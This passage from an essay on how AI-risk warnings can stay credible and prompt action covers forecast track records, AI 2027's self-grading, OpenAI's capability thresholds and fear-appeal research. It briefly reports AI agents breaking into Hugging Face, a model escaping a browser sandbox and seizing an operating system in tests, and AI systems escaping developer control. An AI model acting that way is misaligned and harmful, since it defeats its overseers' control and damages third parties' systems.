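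Some related findings have not held up. Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that experts persuade people more when they express uncertainty. An attempt to replicate this in 2024 failed, according to FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, an entry in a database of replications. Certainty made experts slightly more persuasive, by 0.28 standard deviations, and had no significant effect for non-experts. *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?* (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019) reports two failed attempts to replicate the finding that a climate warning feels more certain if it leaves open when the harm will come rather than whether it will. Two of the team had published the original finding. Giving honest odds may protect an AI researcher's reputation for later, but these results give little reason to expect it to make the researcher more persuasive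 today.

### Fifty years of climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have been setting dates for catastrophe for much longer than people who warn about AI. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, of Carnegie Mellon University, collected 79 predictions of climate-related apocalypse made since 1970. According to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 of the dates had passed by the end of 2020 without the predicted catastrophe. About 43 per cent of the predictions did not mention uncertainty. The biologist Paul Ehrlich described some of his as nearly certain, and the then Prince Charles replaced expired deadlines with new ones.

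The deadlines also kept moving. Predictions made before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away. (Only 11 of the 79 were made before 2000, so the first average is rough.)

Rode and Fischbeck (2021) explain in *Apocalypse now?* that people can observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. The failure rate of 48 out of 48 was therefore the only possible result, however damning it looks. If one of the forecasts had come true, nobody would have been collecting them in 2020. As with other false alarms, the record counts far more against forecasters who claimed near certainty than against those who gave a small chance of catastrophe.

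Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts can make the public distrust climate science itself, including the well-established parts. They think the weak step in a forecast is usually from a physical change to its consequences. Sea levels may rise as predicted without disastrous floods, because people build defences, and the scientists who correctly predicted the rise then share the blame. The worry is reasonable, but they studied forecasts, not the public, so they didn't measure any loss of trust.

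The researchers counted the search results for each forecast, which is the closest thing in this research to a measure of attention. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty about the date had fewer results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts and other people in less than half, so the less qualified forecasters tended to be more visible. Fame could explain part of this, since famous people get more coverage whatever they say. Even so, flat predictions with a fixed date seem to have done well online, and they are the easiest kind to refute, so the certainty that makes a warning visible may later discredit the person who gave it.

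They advise forecasters to "think small" by making frequent forecasts about the near future and stating the uncertainty, so that people can see how accurate a forecaster is before having to trust a big prediction.

### The authors of AI 2027 mark their own work

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt at something like this for AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. It describes how AI might progress from 2025 until it far exceeds human abilities at the end of 2027. The authors deliberately included many predictions that readers could check.

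In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measure, they compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. At that speed, something the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months.

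Some predictions were much less accurate than others. The authors had expected the best score on a test of software repair to rise from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. They had expected the leading company to earn $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. They had imagined that company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found that the lead was two months at most.

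The grade depended on choices the authors made afterwards. Averaging the predictions one by one, instead of by category, would have given 75 per cent. They rejected that method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered too many. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind it, depending on whether it was compared with the forecasting model or with the authors' published graph, which contained an error. They disclosed all this, which is much more than most forecasters do, but an outside judge and a scoring rule fixed in advance would have left them fewer choices to make.

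The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace higher, at between 70 and 90 per cent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had gone badly. Their largest error was about public salience, where the survey they had chosen showed no increase in the importance people gave to AI. They responded that AI seems much more salient than a year earlier and that perhaps they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but forecasters can blame the measure for almost any failed prediction.

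The authors also announced that their forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption makes the forecasts harder to refute. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and if AI arrives later than forecast after many such pauses, the authors can say the assumption didn't hold. They would have to say how much delay each pause accounts for to keep the assumption from becoming an excuse.

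More seriously, the predictions that can be graded are mostly about how capable and profitable AI becomes, while the warning is about what AI systems will want and do. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade the claims about whether a model shares its developers' aims until something goes badly wrong. Accurate revenue predictions give some reason to trust the authors on timing, but much less reason to believe that the AI would turn against people.

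The date in the title is also a problem, because if 2027 ends without the events described, many people will probably think the authors have been proved wrong, whatever probabilities they gave. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when he began writing, but Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post correcting "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed.

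So far, the checkable details seem to have persuaded at least some doubters. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario before publication, expected slower progress and found the scenario farfetched. A year later, they wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. They are professionals who follow AI closely, so their change of mind is weak evidence of how the public would respond.

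Other people can also grade a warning's predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. The scorecard rates three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it states what evidence would change each verdict.

### Thresholds instead of dates

A company can also tie a warning to what an AI system can do, without giving a date. OpenAI has published such thresholds since December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

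On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached it.

The August statement is very hard to refute because it is about what OpenAI knew, and it would still have been true if Astra had turned out to be much weaker. To refute it, someone would have to show that OpenAI could already have ruled the level out, for example because Astra had clearly failed a set of tests. By Kent's standards the statement resembles "a serious possibility", since a reader can't tell whether OpenAI thought the chance was 5 per cent or 90.

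OpenAI did act on its statement, though. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Even a vague warning is easier to take seriously when whoever issues it gives something up.

Outsiders could in principle refute the September statement. If independent experts gave Astra the right tools and full access, and it still couldn't break into well-defended systems, OpenAI would have been wrong. As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and that it combined several operating system flaws to take full control. OpenAI also said that Astra found and used two unknown flaws in another test. The company was reporting these to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real.

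This evidence covers fewer systems than the threshold seems to require. OpenAI described successes against a browser and an operating system, but it doesn't define "many". It also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result, while limiting access to the abilities that a sceptic would want to test. A company that sells AI may gain if people think its model is dangerously powerful. Still, critics have more information for judging the warning than they had in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 without saying what level of danger would justify withholding a model.

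Thresholds avoid most of the risk of tying a warning's credibility to a date. OpenAI's thresholds lost no credibility in any quiet year between 2023 and 2026, and would lose none if the first Critical model arrived in 2035. For the same reason, a threshold alone gives people no idea how soon to prepare or how likely the danger is.

Reaching the threshold also does not show that the danger was real. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added systems to detect misuse. If no serious attack follows, outsiders would not be able to tell whether the safeguards worked or OpenAI overestimated the threat.

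Someone issuing a warning could get some of the advantages of both approaches by forecasting when a threshold will be crossed. For example, they might give a 60 per cent chance that a model anyone can download will meet OpenAI's Critical conditions by the end of 2027, as judged by a government testing institute. If that didn't happen, people would have reason to doubt the forecaster's timing but would have learnt nothing about how much harm such a model could do.

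## Does telling people what they can do keep a warning effective?

People may believe a warning and trust its source but still not know what to do. Research on health messages suggests that useful advice makes people more likely to respond, but most of this research measures the response to a single message. Two of the clearest cases of declining response involved warnings with clear advice. Ukrainians knew to take shelter during an air raid alert, and the students in the app store experiment knew which permissions to refuse, yet both groups responded less as the warnings continued. Advice therefore doesn't prevent fatigue by itself, though a warning without advice may never prompt action.

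### From fear to action or denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages persuade some people and put others off. In this model, people who hear a warning make two judgements, one after the other.

People who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and look for a way to avoid the harm, which leads them to judge efficacy. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, divide efficacy into self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out an action, and response efficacy, the belief that the action would make a difference.

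People who think they can deal with a threat try to control it, usually by following the advice they were given. People who feel that the threat is too much for them try to control their fear instead, and may deny the threat, avoid thinking about it or react against the person who warned them. A more frightening warning then makes them less likely to act.

Someone who reads in the 2023 statement that AI may end humanity may think this very unlikely and ignore the warning, even though no harm could be more severe. A reader who does believe it will look for something to do, but will find only that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", which one person can't bring about. According to the model, this reader will decide the signatories are exaggerating, or will avoid the subject from then on.

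A pollster may not be able to tell people who avoid the subject because they feel helpless from people who avoid it because they have heard too many warnings. But helplessness can set in after the first warning, and the remedy for it is better advice.

### Experiments on frightening messages

*A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Mike Allen, 2000) pooled about a hundred studies of messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. More frightening messages were slightly more persuasive, with average correlations of 0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour. Messages that raised either kind of efficacy had effects of about the same size, from 0.12 to 0.17. Messages with strong fear and strong efficacy changed behaviour most, while those with strong fear and weak efficacy made people most defensive.

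*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. The average person who received such a message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those that didn't. Fear also worked better when the message asked for a one-time action. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

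Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Threatening Communication*. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and only a handful qualified. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no significant effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy changed behaviour by 0.71 standard deviations, but only when the threat was high.

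All three teams think that fear works best when combined with efficacy. They disagree about messages that frighten people without telling them what they can do. Tannenbaum and colleagues consider these messages weaker but still useful, Peters and colleagues consider them useless at best, and Witte and Allen warn that they make people defensive. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour, and their figures of 0.43 and 0.21 come largely from different studies, which may have differed in other ways too. The stricter analysis avoids both problems but includes too few experiments to give precise estimates.

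Both could be right about AI. A warning of extinction might make people more worried and more supportive of regulation without getting them to act, which is roughly what polls have found. However, most of these experiments were about health, where people can protect themselves, for example by giving up smoking. Nobody can personally protect their family from an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

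An experiment on testing sewage for COVID-19 is a closer comparison, because it asked people to support something that public agencies do. *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value* reports the July 2023 experiment, in which 603 Americans saw an explanation of the testing and then one of five messages. Frightening messages led to more support for the testing and stronger intentions to take precautions than hopeful ones did. People who were more tired of COVID-19 messages were less supportive and less willing to take precautions. But participants' average fear was only 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the experiment provides little evidence about messages as alarming as a warning of human extinction.

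### From colour codes to emergency alerts

The United States government issued a generic warning about terrorism for nine years. In March 2002 it introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five colours, from green for a low risk of attack to red for a severe one. The national level never fell to green or blue, the two lowest. It was usually yellow, for "elevated", and officials sometimes raised it to orange. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

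A traveller who heard that the level was orange usually learnt nothing about who might attack, where or when, and got little advice beyond staying alert. When officials gave practical advice, it could make things worse. In February 2003 they suggested keeping duct tape and plastic sheeting at home to seal a room against a chemical or biological attack. Some people rushed to the shops, and comedians mocked the idea. The advice was easy to follow, so self-efficacy was high, but many doubted that tape would save them.

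In 2009 a government task force found that the public was indifferent to the system at best and lacked confidence in it at worst. The Department of Homeland Security replaced it in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Each new alert had to summarise the threat, name the places or kinds of target in danger if officials knew them, and explain what the government was doing and what the public could do. Each alert also needed an end date, so that it couldn't stay in force for years because nobody wanted to cancel it.

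By December 2015 the department hadn't issued a single alert under the new requirements, because no threat had met them. It then added a looser kind of notice, called a bulletin, to describe general trends. People who warn about AI would face the same problem if they spoke only when they knew the target and the date. We also can't tell from this history which fault in the colour codes did the most damage, since they lacked details, advice and an end date all at once.

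Disaster researchers recommend much the same contents for emergency alerts. In a 1990 review, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen concluded that a warning should cover the hazard, the place, the time, what to do and who is giving it. The table compares an illustrative flood alert with the extinction statement.

| Element | Flood alert | *Statement on AI Risk* |
|---|---|---|
| Source | National Weather Service | More than 350 named signatories |
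| Hazard | Fast-rising water that can sweep away cars | Human extinction from AI |
| Place | The valley below the dam | Everywhere, by implication |
| Time | Until 6.30 this evening | None |
| What to do | Move to higher ground now | Make the risk a global priority |

Even the best-written AI warning can't offer an equivalent of higher ground, because the protection has to come from companies and governments.

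### Sharing gloom and planting trees

Climate change poses a similar problem, since no individual can stop it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information about it, and effort on a task that paid for real trees.

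In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, participants could choose to do a deliberately dull task, searching screens of numbers for particular combinations. The comparison group had the same choice after reading a literary passage.

Gloomy messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing by 12.1 per cent. The largest gains in belief and policy support were much smaller. Making climate change feel closer increased belief by 2.3 per cent, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support by 2.6 per cent. None of the 11 approaches made people do more of the tree-planting task, and several made them do less. Sinclair and colleagues point out that some of the approaches that worked best for one outcome, such as sharing, clearly harmed another, such as action.

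A campaigner who judged these messages by how often people shared them would choose the gloomy ones, but no more trees would be planted. AI warnings that spread widely on social media could also fail to lead to further action, because sharing a post takes a second and people may feel they have then done their part.

The result also casts some doubt on the idea that a clear request is enough. Everyone in the experiment had a simple task that did some good, so both kinds of efficacy should have been fairly high, yet raising people's worry didn't make them work harder. One of the 11 approaches even described collective action that had succeeded. Perhaps a few trees seemed pointless against a global problem. Or some participants may have had less patience for hunting through numbers because they had just finished a reading or writing exercise. The experiment can't show how much the request mattered,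 because everyone received one.

### Making AI seem controllable

Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026) summarises an expert survey that concludes individuals alone cannot handle the changes AI brings. For AI, efficacy therefore depends largely on what people think others can do. Someone may be sure they can write to a politician but believe the politician can't do anything. Researchers call confidence in a government or company "proxy efficacy", and confidence in what people can achieve together "collective efficacy".

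For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to explain social issues, looked for messages that make AI seem controllable. It surveyed 7,867 US adults in three rounds between July 2022 and March 2023, randomly assigning them to read a short message about AI or nothing. Messages describing the people who choose an AI system's data, design the system and check its results reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 per cent in one version and 6 per cent in another.

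Focus groups and interviews suggested a larger change. Some participants who had thought AI might one day "take over" were reassured when they read that it finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. They began to talk about AI as something people could control. In interviews, the comparison of AI to an amplifier that makes society's biases louder led people to suggest remedies, including more regulation and better training for programmers.

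But the FrameWorks Institute made people feel more in control partly by making them less afraid. It regards the fear that AI threatens humanity as a misconception, and it wants that fear in the background so that people can concentrate on harms such as biased policing. The approach suits that purpose, but in a warning about loss of control it removes the sense of threat along with the helplessness, and in Witte's model people who see no threat have no reason to act. The reassurance is also doubtful, because an AI system doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had shown that they were conscious.

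The surveys also don't answer the main question about efficacy. FrameWorks Institute asked respondents separately whether the government, companies and society as a whole could reduce bias in AI, but it has not published the results. It also tested one message about society's responsibility to act and another about the government's, and recommends neither. Its evidence that people felt more able to influence AI comes from small groups and interviews, and none of the research measured whether they took any action.

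Part of the advice would still suit a warning about catastrophe. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners not to present AI as unstoppable or leave individuals to deal with it alone. It recommends showing which people and institutions make the decisions, and asking for public action. Someone worried about AI systems escaping can honestly say that a company chose how to isolate its tests and that a law could require better isolation.

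### Who signs a petition

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both what people wanted and whether they acted on it. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a politician's speech, invented by the researchers. The speech was about how AI and automation affect jobs, not about extinction. It was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a comparison group read no speech.

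Without a speech, 64 per cent of people wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic speech increased the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly change the share willing to sign. The optimistic speech reduced the share willing to sign by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5.

Research on fear appeals would predict this gap, but the experiment can't show that low efficacy caused it. The pessimistic speaker predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, then promised policies to protect workers. Listeners may have concluded that the leader would act and they didn't need to. To test efficacy, the researchers would have had to give some people the same prediction with better advice.

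About 43 per cent of the whole sample chose a petition they were willing to sign, but only roughly one in fifteen of them (320 people, or 2.8 per cent of the sample) went on to sign one on Change.org. The survey company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also couldn't match signatures with the speeches people had read, so they couldn't tell whether the pessimistic speech produced more signatures than the others.

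Of the 320, 52 per cent signed a petition for balanced policies that would both promote AI and protect workers, 36 per cent signed the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. Moderation seems to have been popular, but all three petitions asked politicians for a general approach rather than a specific law, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a precise request.

The speeches also had no lasting effect on policy views. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different speeches no longer differed in the policies they wanted. A request may have to reach people while the warning is still on their minds, which is a reason to make it along with the warning rather than wait for concern to build up.

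### Requests that a voter or a legislator can carry out

If the protection has to come from governments, the most useful advice in an AI warning is a policy request. A good request specifies a decision, the person who can make it and the deadline, as in "Ask your senator to vote for the incident-reporting bill before the recess". "Demand safe AI" leaves the reader to work out those details. Engagious' focus groups also supported specific measures more than a general call for "more regulation".

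Voters and legislators can do very different things, so one request won't suit both. The assessments in the table are judgements rather than findings.

| Request | Who can do it | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a representative about a named bill | A voter, in a few minutes | A bill exists and the vote is still open | One letter seldom changes a vote |
| Ask every local candidate for a public position on outside testing of AI models | A voter or local group, before an election | Candidates want the group's votes | Candidates can make vague promises |
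| Support a rule that companies must report serious AI incidents | A legislator | An agency can receive and check the reports | It reveals failures after they happen |
| Require outside tests before companies release powerful models | A legislator, with a majority | Testers have access and can delay a release | Tests can miss dangers, or come after a model has escaped |
| Support an international ban on superintelligence | A legislator can endorse it, but governments must negotiate it | Rival countries agree and can check one another | It may seem impossible |

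A legislator has more power than a voter but less attention to spare. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) says that AI's effect on work was barely on the American policy agenda until 2026, when public anxiety and the coming elections produced so many proposals that the result was "a soup, not a plan". Another general warning leaves the legislator's overworked aide to choose the remedy. It helps to ask for something the legislator can do alone, such as sponsoring a bill or questioning a minister.

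ControlAI's campaign in Britain asked politicians to take the small step of signing a statement, while pursuing the larger goal of binding regulation. A warning of extinction can therefore still give politicians something to do.

### When the request seems too small

A feasible request can make a terrible danger sound less serious. A listener might reason that somebody who believed AI may kill everyone would ask for more than a letter. The 2003 advice to buy duct tape had this problem, and so do campaigns that ask people to fight climate change by recycling. Sinclair and colleagues note that people prefer recycling to more effective steps such as flying less. They also mention the argument that too much attention to individuals' carbon footprints can make large-scale policies seem less urgent. The oil company British Petroleum developed the footprint approach, and there is little evidence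 that it works.

A small act can still be worth doing if the danger is large enough. Suppose a law would reduce the chance of human extinction from 10 to 8 per cent, and 10,000 letters, each taking a few minutes to write, would raise the chance of passing it by 5 percentage points. Together the letters would reduce the risk by 5 per cent of 2 points, or 0.1 of a percentage point. On average, each letter would reduce it by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, that is equal to saving 800 lives.

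These figures are invented, and the answer changes completely if the law would do nothing or politicians ignore letters. The calculation also wouldn't comfort most people, because the letter writer would almost certainly make no difference. But it does show that someone can believe a danger is enormous and still make a modest request. Listeners who take the modesty as a sign of insincerity are mistaken, though understandably so when the warner hasn't explained how the request would help.

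A request as large as the danger may seem impossible to meet. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, for example, might be a proportionate response to a serious risk of extinction, but a voter who thinks it can't happen will feel as helpless as one who received no advice. Meyer and Otto caution that officials may also take the warner less seriously. Both huge and small requests risk what Witte calls low response efficacy, because people may doubt that the huge one will happen or that the small one would matter.

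Warners can reduce both problems by explaining how the small step leads to the large one. For example, they could ask voters to support incident reporting and explain that the reports would show how often AI systems escape. That record could then persuade governments to require outside tests or negotiate limits. Warners should also admit that reporting alone wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. Otherwise, people who help pass a reporting law may think the danger is over, and will then have reason to feel misled by the next warning.
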